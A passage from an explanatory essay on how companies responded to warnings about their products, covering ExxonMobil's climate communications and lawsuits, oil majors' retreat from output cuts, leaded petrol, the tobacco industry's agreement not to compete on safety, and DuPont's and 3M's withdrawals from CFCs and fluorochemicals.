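| Carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million rather than 450 | 1982: about 1.3°C more warming | 2015: nobody really knows, because the models are not good enough |

Meanwhile the company kept investing in oil. Supran and colleagues used five studies that its scientists produced between 1982 and 2005 to derive a carbon budget, the amount of carbon that people could still emit while holding warming to about 2°C. The resulting estimates for 2015 to 2100 ranged from 251 to 716 billion tonnes, which includes the recent estimate of 442 to 651 billion. Staying within such a budget may require companies to leave some of their oil in the ground. Supran and Oreskes found that company staff alluded to this risk in 24 documents, most of them internal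 or academic, but that the company never mentioned it in an advertisement.

### Which of the companies' replies hold up?

ExxonMobil's first defence is that it hid nothing. In 2015 it cited more than 50 peer-reviewed publications and decades of work with the Department of Energy and leading universities. When the study of its projections came out in 2023, a spokesman told Scientific American that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. The company is largely right, and the close match between its forecasts and academic ones supports its defence. A government that wanted to limit emissions in 1990 could have justified doing so without Exxon's files.

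But the same defence makes the advertisements harder to excuse. If the company kept pace with the science, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, had little basis for writing in 2000 that scientists could not yet make reasonable predictions.

ExxonMobil has also maintained that its statements were consistent with its understanding of the science. This is plausible for some of them, because scientists were uncertain about how severe the effects would be, and an advertisement that warned about the cost of a treaty could express an honest opinion. It is much less plausible for the advertisements that questioned whether people were warming the planet at all. The company's own projections of warming had an uncertainty of 21 percent either way, close to the 16 percent of the academic models, and that range excluded zero.

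Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, instead objected to the method, saying that the study covered less than 3 percent of the company's advertisements and blurred the line between Exxon and Mobil. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that the company took a position on warming in at most 4 percent of its advertisements, so any relevant sample had to be small. By then they had also enlarged the sample and found the same result.

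Swarup's second objection is stronger. Mobil placed the advertisements before the merger, but the internal documents in the original sample came from Exxon, so they don't show what Mobil knew. Mobil's 1983 status report partly answers this objection, as does the fact that the merged company later published doubts under its own name.

Two further replies are that customers wanted the oil, and that if one company had stopped selling it, they would have bought it from another. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, treat the company's emphasis on consumer "demand" as a rhetorical device. It was one, but it was also substantially true. In the 1980s people had no ready substitute for petrol and heating oil, and a sudden halt in supply would itself have done great harm. Other producers, many of them state-owned, had oil to sell.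 If Exxon had left the business, its shareholders would have lost a great deal and the climate would have gained much less. How much less depends on how much of Exxon's supply its rivals would have replaced, a question for later.

Demand and competition are therefore good explanations of why Exxon kept producing, but they do not explain the public statements. Drivers would have bought just as much petrol if the company had described the science accurately or said nothing about it. A company that wants to hold back but fears its rivals also has good reason to want a law that binds them all, but Exxon and Mobil campaigned against such laws.

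In a 1996 advertisement, Mobil argued that if only the developed countries cut emissions, their heavy industry would move to countries with looser rules. This was a fair criticism of any treaty that exempted much of the world, but Mobil could have objected to a treaty's terms without also suggesting, as it had in 1993, that warming might be beneficial.

The documents better fit a simpler explanation, that each company did what protected its profits. DuPont could protect its profits from PFOA by keeping the harm secret, while the oil companies needed governments not to act, and public doubt made action less likely. Nobody has shown how much the advertisements delayed action, and voters' dislike of expensive fuel might have caused much of the delay anyway.

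### Did any oil company hold back?

Among the largest private oil companies, BP and Shell went furthest in restraining themselves. Both left the Global Climate Coalition in the late 1990s. In a 1997 speech at Stanford University, BP's chief executive, John Browne, argued for acting on the climate before the science was certain. BP then cut the emissions from its own operations and invested in solar power, which it gave up in 2011. None of this reduced the amount of oil and gas BP sold, and most of the emissions from those fuels come from customers burning them.

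BP made a more demanding promise in August 2020, to cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent by 2030. No law required the cut, so it would have been a clear case of restraint if BP had made it by closing fields rather than selling them. But oil was cheap because the pandemic had kept people at home, so the sacrifice looked smaller than usual. Prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In February 2023 BP reduced the planned cut to 25 percent, and two years later it dropped the plan, raised its spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and cut its spending on cleaner energy.

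Shell followed a similar course. In 2021 it told investors that its oil output had peaked and would fall by 1 or 2 percent a year. In 2023 it decided to hold output steady instead, saying it had already made the reduction. Part of that reduction came from selling its fields in the Permian Basin, in Texas, to ConocoPhillips, which kept pumping. The majority state-owned Danish energy company Ørsted left oil and gas altogether, but it also sold its fields to a company that kept producing from them.

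Investors pushed oil companies both toward oil and away from it. BP's share price jumped on the day it weakened its target, but it also reported record profits that morning, so the new target may not have been the cause. By early 2025 the hedge fund Elliott Management had built a stake of about 5 percent in BP and was pressing for higher returns. At ExxonMobil, a small fund called Engine No. 1 persuaded shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board in 2021, arguing that the company was unprepared for a world that used less oil. Both funds based their arguments on the value of the shares. Shareholders tolerated a shift away from oil when they expected it to be profitable, and BP gave up its promise when it found that oil was more profitable.

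### Where the lawsuits stand

Nearly 60 US state and local governments have sued fossil fuel companies over climate change, according to the companies' count in Reuters' *Facing climate lawsuits, Big Oil again turns to U.S. Supreme Court* (2026). They want billions of dollars for damage from events such as floods, fires and heat. Private plaintiffs have sued too. The advocacy group Center for Climate Integrity's tracker, *Big Oil Accountability Lawsuits*, includes a homeowners' class action in Washington State and a wrongful-death claim. In July 2026 the cases were still moving slowly toward trial, according to Yoder's *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'* (2026). New York State lost an earlier case that did reach trial, in which it accused ExxonMobil of misleading investors about climate risk.

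The distinction between selling oil and misleading the public has become central in court. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018 to make them pay for local climate damage. The companies argue that Boulder is trying to regulate worldwide emissions, which they say federal law does not let a state do. Boulder's lawyer told the US Supreme Court on 5 October 2026 that the case concerns deception.

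*Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) describes a divided court. Justice Elena Kagan asked where the Constitution contains the principle that the companies rely on. Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed to past rulings that limit what states can do about pollution from elsewhere. Several justices wondered whether the court should hear the case before a Colorado court has finished with it. If the court decides to wait, Boulder can proceed. A tie is also possible because Justice Samuel Alito, who owns oil shares, has withdrawn.

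The court had not ruled by early December. The Trump administration supports the companies, and Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to protect them. Kusnetz (2026) writes in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that a ruling could determine the outcome of more than two dozen similar claims.

Meanwhile, suits against oil companies have continued in state courts. On 2 November 2026 an Oregon judge denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss a suit in which Multnomah County (2026) demands over $51 billion, partly for the deadly heat wave of 2021. She accepted that the wrong at issue was the alleged deception, and that emissions were only a link between that deception and the damage. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts attorney general's office has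 filed previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations.

Even a complete victory for Multnomah County would come very late. If the defendants had to pay the full $51 billion in 2026, that would be worth about $1 billion in 1984, discounted at the 9.8 percent used for DuPont. Exxon's exploration and capital budgets at the start of that decade came to roughly that much every five weeks. This is one county's claim, and 60 awards of the same size would have been worth about $60 billion in 1984, enough to worry any board. But an executive in 1984 would have had to foresee those awards more than forty years ahead, under legal theories that American courts have still not settled.

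## What did the makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes do when warned?

The makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes answered warnings by stressing the doubts before the oil companies did. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which later became Exxon, did so in the 1920s, when it began selling leaded petrol, and the US cigarette makers did so from 1953. These companies had to respond because scientists had warned in public, whereas DuPont could keep quiet about PFOA.

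### Why General Motors chose lead

Early car engines suffered from knock, in which some of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment and wastes power. Between 1916 and 1921 a team at General Motors (GM) tried many additives to prevent it. *Ethyl*, a history of the additive GM chose (Kovarik, 2005), describes how the team's leaders, Charles Kettering and Thomas Midgley, settled on tetraethyl lead, a liquid that works at 2 to 4 grams per gallon. It was not the best additive they had found, but a penny's worth would treat a gallon. In 1923 Midgley calculated that GM could take 20 percent of the petrol market and earn 3 cents on each gallon, or about $36 million a year.

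GM put leaded petrol on sale in February 1923. The following year it set up the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil to market the additive. DuPont, which owned part of GM, was already making it. The partners were in a hurry. In 1923 Irénée du Pont, DuPont's president, told his technical director that "every day saved means one day advantage over possible competition".

Ethyl alcohol, the alcohol in drinks, also prevented knock when it made up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel, and drivers in about two dozen countries already used it. A common explanation is that GM chose lead because it could patent lead but not alcohol, which anyone with a still could make. GM held the patent on using tetraethyl lead in fuel and Standard Oil had patented a way of making it, so together they could profit from every treated gallon.

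But Midgley had also patented a blend of alcohol and petrol in 1920, according to *Timeline*, a chronology of leaded petrol and its alternatives. A patent on one blend could hardly have given GM control of such a widely used fuel, so patents probably did favour lead, though less simply than the common explanation suggests. Lead also appealed to oil companies because a few grams of it displaced almost no petrol, whereas alcohol would have taken up as much as a fifth of every gallon.

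Historians disagree about whether the companies had a real choice. David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz wrote in 1989 that tetraethyl lead allowed the car to develop essentially as we know it, and a 1986 textbook on lead said that nobody had found a cost-effective substitute. Kovarik thinks these writers accepted the industry's account. In 1922 Midgley told automotive engineers that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knock. In 1925, when leaded petrol was under attack, he told chemists that lead was "the only material available". A few months later, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote privately to Kettering that benzene blends were at least as good as leaded petrol.

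The companies' claim that no alternative existed was therefore false. It is harder to tell whether alcohol could have served the whole country as cheaply. In 1925 the Ford Motor Company reported that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to produce. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of blended fuel would have cost between 1 and 4 cents, and it would have replaced some of the petrol. The extra cost looks small, but Ford was promoting alcohol, and nobody had yet tried to supply it nationwide.

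GM's own researchers once expected alcohol to replace petrol, because they believed oil would run short within decades. They saw lead as a stopgap that would help carmakers develop engines that could later run on alcohol. Then drillers found more oil, and leaded petrol became very profitable.

### The warnings and the deaths

Before leaded petrol went on sale, scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale had warned Midgley or Kettering about the lead additive. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked with it for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". In 1922 the US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might be a serious menace to public health. Midgley replied that GM had considered the problem very seriously, but had "no actual experimental data".

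GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust fumes, under a contract that gave GM control over the results and when to release them. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, objected that the researchers had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust build up.

The workers who made the additive were the first to die. Seven died at GM's and DuPont's plants between September 1923 and autumn 1924, and nobody outside the partnership connected the deaths. In September 1924 DuPont engineers visited Standard Oil's new plant at Bayway, New Jersey, and found its precautions "grossly inadequate". The next month workers there began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Kovarik puts the total number of deaths at the three companies' plants at 19 or more, though the figures in his later article for The Conversation add up to 17.

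Midgley met the press on 30 October. He poured the additive over his hands, sniffed it for a minute and blamed the injuries on workers who had ignored instructions. New Jersey's labour authorities closed the plant a few days later, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

### A halt of about a year

In May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales nationwide while the Public Health Service investigated. This was real restraint, because most of the country had no ban and the companies gave up income from a product they had high hopes for. But it was made easier because they had already lost some large markets, feared losing more, and had offered only to wait for the government's findings.

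The Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, called a conference in Washington on 20 May. More than 100 people attended. Howard argued that civilization rested on oil and motors, and that the industry could not give up a "gift from heaven" just because it might be hazardous. Hamilton urged the companies to find something else. The organizers had planned to hear from people who claimed to have safer additives, but decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's remit. They closed the conference after one day.

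Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had predicted the month before that the poisoning would develop very slowly. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he expected leaded petrol to be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* recounts that he also thought 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would not recognize lead poisoning in a patient who had inhaled lead.

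A committee of six medical experts then had about seven months to decide whether leaded petrol endangered the public. They relied on a study of workers at garages and filling stations in two Ohio cities, some of whom had damaged red blood cells but no obvious signs of poisoning. They estimated everyone else's exposure from a test by Ethyl's laboratory, which suggested that 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine.

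Engines could not have kept retaining lead at that rate for long. A car that used 500 gallons a year, each with 3 grams of the additive, would have collected more than half a kilogram of lead in its engine every year. The laboratory had run its engine for only 1,000 hours, and Kovarik points out that lead would have built up only at first. When independent scientists measured the air in city streets in the 1960s, they found far more lead than the committee had estimated.

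In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban at that time. Its members warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and that the investigation must not lapse. One of them also recommended an intensive search for lead-free additives. The government neither continued the investigation nor undertook the search. The pause in production was brief, as *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* notes, and within a few years nearly all US petrol contained lead.

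The halt ended because the companies had made it conditional on a government finding, and the government issued one before anyone had studied the public for long. The companies could resume sales without proof that the product was safe, and nobody required them to pay for the further research the committee wanted.

### Kehoe's rule

When warned, the leaded petrol industry paid for its own research, led by Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who also ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe's rule, named after him, holds that a product should stay on sale until someone proves that it does harm. The rule has some appeal, since almost any product frightens someone and regulators cannot ban them all. But it leaves the public exposed to a harmful product until the harm is proved, and for four decades the industry paid for most of the research that might have proved it.

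Kehoe argued that people had always had lead in their bodies, and that it was harmless below a threshold. He set the threshold for visible symptoms at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children. Regulators later lowered their limit for children, in steps, to 10. American children under six averaged 16.5 in the mid-1970s, well below Kehoe's threshold but above the later limit.

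The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had been trying to measure the age of the Earth. He found so much lead in the air, the water and his own hair that he had to invent a cleaner way of working. Earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level. In 1965 Patterson published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere held 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe, one of the paper's reviewers, called him "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. Patterson lost his research funding, and oil-industry members of a university board pressed his dean to dismiss him.

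After Randolph Byers reported in 1943 that 20 children with lead poisoning had behaviour problems, lead industry officials offered him research money and then threatened to sue him. The harm also took longer to establish partly because laboratories could not reliably measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s. Better-funded independent scientists might have found it sooner, but probably not as early as 1926.

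### How leaded petrol ended

In 1972 the EPA proposed limits on lead in petrol to protect health. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* explains that the EPA read the Clean Air Act as allowing regulation without irrefutable evidence of harm, the opposite of Kehoe's rule. Ethyl sued and won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court ruled that the EPA could regulate as a precaution.

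By then GM also wanted lead out of petrol. It had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, at least four years after it began working on the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gases. Lead ruins the converter's platinum surfaces, so GM needed unleaded fuel to sell its cars after Congress ordered deep cuts in exhaust pollution in 1970.

The US phased out leaded petrol over 21 years, from the first limits in 1975 to the ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996. Over that period, the average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after GM's first sale.

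An EPA study in 1985 estimated that as many as 5,000 Americans a year had been dying of heart disease caused by lead, according to Type Investigations (2000). *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* puts premature deaths worldwide in the millions, and also reports lost intelligence and behavioural harm in children. The World Bank estimated in 1996 that health care savings from switching to other additives would be more than ten times the cost.

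### Why cigarette makers agreed not to compete on safety

Smokers buy the product that injures them, so competition should have protected them better than it protected people who breathed exhaust fumes. A company could win customers by advertising a less dangerous cigarette, but the advertisement would also remind people that cigarettes are dangerous.

Suppose two cigarette companies have 100 customers each. If either claims to be safer, 20 customers of each company give up smoking. If only one makes the claim, it also takes 30 customers from its silent rival. A company therefore ends up with 110 customers if only it makes the claim, 100 if neither does, 80 if both do, and 50 if only its rival does.

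| | Its rival stays silent | Its rival claims to be safer |
|---|---|---|
| It stays silent | 100 | 50 |
| It claims to be safer | 110 | 80 |

Each company gains by making the claim, whatever its rival does. If both make it, each ends up with 80 customers and 40 people stop smoking. The companies can keep all 200 customers only by agreeing to stay silent.

In December 1953, as research linked smoking to lung cancer, the presidents of five US cigarette companies met and agreed not to compete on health risk. According to a planning memo from the public relations firm they hired, quoted in the federal appeals ruling *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2009), no company was to seek "a competitive advantage" by hinting that its product was less risky, or to advertise that a filter or anything else made its brand "less likely to cause you-know-what".

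On 4 January 1954 cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page newspaper advertisement. They said that they believed their products were not injurious and that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business. They also promised to fund objective research. By then the companies had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief that summarizes the evidence.

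The tobacco industry's joint research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, funded scientists but shared its work with the companies' lawyers, who used special projects to obtain favourable results and witnesses for court cases. A second joint body, the Tobacco Institute, denied any link between smoking and disease. Its executive committee, composed of the companies' chief executives, insisted on a "united front" and warned that the whole industry would be vulnerable if any company followed its self-interest, especially in advertising.

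In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), a federal racketeering case, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the cigarette companies had deceived smokers for decades. She accepted that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964, so in 1954 the companies could fairly say that smoking had not been proven to cause disease. But they kept saying so for about forty years, while acknowledging in private that it did.

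The government also alleged that the companies had a "Gentlemen's Agreement" not to develop a cigarette to sell as less hazardous, and to limit biological research in their own laboratories (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005, *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry*). The alleged reason for limiting the research was that doing it would suggest they took the danger seriously.

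Cancer Research UK (2006) reported that the trial had revealed a "gentleman's agreement", but company papers suggest that some members broke the part about research. In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's research director, urged the company to do more of its own biological research, writing that some rivals were increasing theirs despite "previous arrangements" (SourceWatch, *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development*). *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*, by Bergman and Zill, reproduces a 1969 memo describing an R.J. Reynolds experiment in which rats developed emphysema from cigarette smoke. The companies evidently wanted to know the facts even while they told the public that the question was open.

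The evidence that the companies withheld safer products is weaker still. Kessler concluded that the government had not proved that they deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. A lawyer for Reynolds said that the companies had put potentially safer cigarettes on the market.

Cigarette companies also competed for worried smokers by promoting "light" and "low tar" brands that seemed less harmful. These brands did not make smokers any safer, because people made up for the missing nicotine by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. The companies knew by the early 1970s that smokers did this.

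The cigarette makers coordinated to protect sales, whereas rivals in other industries have coordinated to reduce harm. Liggett, a maker of discount cigarettes, eventually admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and helped the authorities in their cases against the other cigarette makers.

The companies had agreed in the late 1990s to pay $246 billion towards the cost of treating smokers. In the racketeering case the government sought another $280 billion of past revenue, but an appeals court ruled that the law allowed only remedies against future violations. Kessler therefore ordered the companies to publish corrections. They appealed for years, and the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* records that the corrections ran as advertisements in 2017 and 2018, more than six decades after the Frank Statement.

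## Why did DuPont give up CFCs, and 3M its fluorochemicals?

While DuPont was releasing PFOA in West Virginia, it was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making them, although no law yet required it to stop completely. Twelve years later 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, gave up that chemical and several related chemicals.

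### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe to handle. It also means that they survive for decades in the air, long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Losing ozone lets more of that light through, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops. The damage also continues long after production ends, because CFCs already released keep rising into the stratosphere.

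### Years of opposition

In 1972, before anyone had accused it of causing harm, DuPont invited other makers to discuss what happened to the nearly one billion pounds of fluorocarbons that entered the air each year. Nineteen companies then formed a panel that eventually paid for at least $20 million of outside research, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, warned that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer.

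The Greenpeace case study *Du Pont* quotes a June 1975 newspaper advertisement in which the company promised to stop production "should reputable evidence show" a health hazard. The advertisement did not say who would judge the evidence. Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, describes how DuPont challenged Rowland at every turn. As late as 1982, a DuPont scientist argued in print that CFCs were short-lived, although the company's own scientists later agreed that the question had largely been settled in the 1970s.

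Consumers turned against CFCs sooner than DuPont did. Johnson Wax dropped them from its spray cans in 1975, other brands followed, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans. European makers kept selling them for that use. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont and other American makers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market as a result. They were also left with spare capacity, and CFC prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade.

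In 1980 the EPA proposed to restrict the remaining uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of CFC makers and their business customers. Its members included small firms in every congressional district, which had more influence on legislators than a few chemical giants could have had. After Ronald Reagan won that year's election, further rules looked unlikely and DuPont all but halted its search for substitutes. Linden says it had spent $15 million on the search, while Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts the figure at about $70 million.

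Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, said the substitutes could never compete because they cost more. That was probably true, since no buyer had a reason to pay extra to protect the ozone layer for everyone else. A rule against CFCs would have given buyers a reason, but DuPont was lobbying against such a rule.

DuPont could cite some science in its defense in these years. In 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of the eventual ozone loss from more than 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. Part of the 1983 update suggested that the loss might be less severe than expected if CFC production stayed flat, and DuPont's representatives told one meeting after another that the market was mature. But output grew by about 7 percent a year after 1982, fast enough to double in ten years. DuPont's managers said that they did not see the growth coming until 1986.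 This is hard to believe, because in March 1983 a trade journal had predicted growth of 4 to 5 percent a year. Robert Watson, a leading atmospheric scientist who had accepted the company's assurances, later called them lies.

### Two changes of course

In 1985, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The following June, two scientists in DuPont's CFC division, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found that ozone fell significantly in almost every scenario.

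That September DuPont announced its support for a treaty to limit emissions worldwide. The company still denied any immediate danger, but conceded that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It also said that substitutes could be on sale in volume within about five years if the market or regulators provided the incentive.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty but opposed going further. The chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* records that three US senators asked the company in February 1988 to stop making CFCs, that its chairman refused in March, and that DuPont reversed itself three weeks later. Between the refusal and the reversal, on 15 March, an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone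 over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. DuPont then said it would end production by about 2000, as substitutes became available.

### Did the science change DuPont's mind?

DuPont said it followed the evidence. One of its managers told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week of the decision. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas, also gives scientists much of the credit, arguing that a network of researchers and officials influenced both DuPont and the US government. McFarland worked with such researchers as the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel.

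This explanation fits March 1988 very well, because DuPont went from a flat refusal to a promise within days of the panel's report. It fits 1986 less well, because the clearest evidence that chlorine caused the Antarctic hole came a year after DuPont first changed course, when a research aircraft flew into the hole in September 1987. C&EN (1988), a chemical industry magazine, reported that chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, rose to about 500 times its normal level as ozone plummeted.

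Falkner points out that even after the panel's report, DuPont could have defended the Montreal cuts as a sensible compromise, as most industries that used CFCs did.

### How much money was at stake?

The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year in 1988. DuPont had about a quarter of the world market, which implies CFC sales of roughly $675 million, a little over 2 percent of its total revenue of about $30 billion.

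The CFC business was also not very profitable. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont saw a chance to replace a cheap bulk chemical with expensive specialty ones that only a few large companies could make. They report that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. Customers would pay that much only if governments restricted CFCs, but they could afford it because refrigerant is a tiny part of a refrigerator's cost.

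Suppose DuPont sells 100 tonnes of CFCs at $1.50 a kilogram, bringing in $150,000. If it replaces them with something five times as expensive, it needs to sell only 20 tonnes to match that revenue. At ten times the price, it needs to sell only 10 tonnes.

DuPont's CFC patents ran out too early to support a common version of this argument, in which their expiry led the company to want a ban. Thomas Lyon writes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003) that DuPont held them only until the late 1940s, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part. Patents on the substitutes could have mattered more.

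Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, disputes another popular claim, that the treaty was easy because industry already had a substitute. Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) quotes him as saying that the main companies had found serious problems with every alternative, and expected any serious replacement to cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. In *Lost in ozone again* (2011), a blog post about the dispute, Parson adds that the decisive technical advances came after governments had decided on the 50 percent cut, and that companies pursued them because the cut was coming.

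In the same post, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. calls this overstated. DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, as a possible replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A chemist can know that a molecule would work years before anyone has tested it for safety, built a factory to make it or redesigned compressors to use it. In 1988 DuPont, which had just given up on a promising solvent because it proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, warned that HFC-134a was at least five years away. A year later the company said it would begin commercial production by the end of 1990. Parson's evidence therefore counts against the idea that DuPont had a product ready and wanted a law to help sell it, but is compatible with Maxwell and Briscoe's claim that DuPont expected to win a race to develop one.

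The race paid less than DuPont had hoped. Electronics manufacturers, its most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to water-based cleaning or did without cleaning. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, only 15 percent of the applications that had once used ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to other fluorinated ones. If each application had used the same amount, DuPont would have sold 15 tonnes in the example above. That would have brought in $112,500 at five times the old price, which is less than before, and $225,000 at ten times, which is more. Because the profit was uncertain, it explains DuPont's decision less well than it seems to in hindsight.

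### Rules at home and rivals abroad

By 1986 Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up. The treaty that DuPont supported was slower and milder than that.

Lawsuits were a much smaller threat. A person with skin cancer could hardly have proved that CFCs caused it, let alone whose.

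Unlike the American ban on spray cans, a treaty would also bind DuPont's competitors. DuPont said in 1986 that only cooperation among countries would be effective, and Maxwell and Briscoe found that its support depended on assurances that European makers would gain no advantage. The Protocol also included trade barriers, which gave other countries a reason to join. DuPont had therefore offered to restrain itself if countries acted together, and governments then met that condition.

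Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, treat such cases as a general pattern. They argue that environmental rules work best when the regulated companies gain from them, because those companies then lobby to keep the rules while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. They call these situations "Stiglerian", after the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often shape regulation to suit themselves. In "Olsonian" situations, named after Mancur Olson, the benefits are spread thinly instead, and powerful losers have to be bought off. An earlier version of the argument, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* (1993), states outright that the costs in the Stiglerian case fall on consumers and on companies that would have liked to enter the market.

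CFCs fit Stigler's description because they had fewer than half a dozen major producers and millions of buyers who each paid a little more. Oil does not fit it, because restrictions would take away the companies' main business. This may help explain why DuPont came to support a treaty while Exxon fought one.

The best explanation for DuPont's change of course in 1986 is that it expected American regulation and wanted its rivals to face the same rules. Low profits made the change easier to accept, but profits had been low for years without prompting it. The new science best explains the timing of DuPont's withdrawal announcement in 1988, although its effect is hard to separate from fear of regulation, because DuPont's managers knew that the panel's findings would bring tighter limits. One of its vice-presidents also warned that a competitor would announce a withdrawal first if DuPont did not.

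### Was it restraint?

DuPont announced its withdrawal ten days after the US Senate voted unanimously to ratify the Protocol. About half of the reduction was therefore compliance with a forthcoming law. The other half went beyond anything governments had agreed, so it counts as restraint, though DuPont gave up little by it.

The cost also proved lower than DuPont had claimed. In January 1990 the company testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the campaign site Cry Wolf Project. Less than two years later, it adopted 1996 as its own deadline after new findings that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991).

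Lyon argues that DuPont's announcement convinced regulators that a complete phase-out was affordable, which no lobbyist could have done. In 1990 governments amended the treaty to end CFC production by 2000. The German company Hoechst stopped earlier, in 1994. CFCs had accounted for only 0.5 percent of its turnover, and it was already moving out of low-profit bulk chemicals.

Andersen and colleagues report that 99 percent of the production of controlled substances had ended by 2017, and they expect chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere to return to their pre-1980 levels around mid-century. The delay still did damage, because the world produced nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988, after the US had banned most spray-can uses and while DuPont was resisting further controls. HFC-134a, one of the substitutes, turned out to be a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments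 agreed to phase down HFCs.

### 3M's withdrawal

3M made PFOA and a similar chemical, PFOS, which it used to make Scotchgard fabric protector and firefighting foam. On 16 May 2000 it announced that it would stop making both, along with related chemicals. These products brought in about 2 percent of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, or about $320 million.

3M had received warnings for 25 years. In 1975 two outside scientists told the company that they had found a fluorine compound, apparently of the kind it made, in blood from blood banks. The next year 3M found such compounds in its own workers' blood, and in 1978 monkeys died in its tests of PFOS. In the late 1990s its scientists confirmed that blood-bank samples from across the United States contained PFOS, and the company reported this to the EPA in 1998.

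3M presented its withdrawal as voluntary and said the chemicals did no harm at the levels found in people. Within days, EPA officials said they would have moved to pull PFOS from the market if 3M had not acted. No rule required 3M to withdraw the chemicals in May 2000, so the withdrawal counts as restraint. But once the EPA had the blood data, 3M could no longer expect to keep selling PFOS for long.

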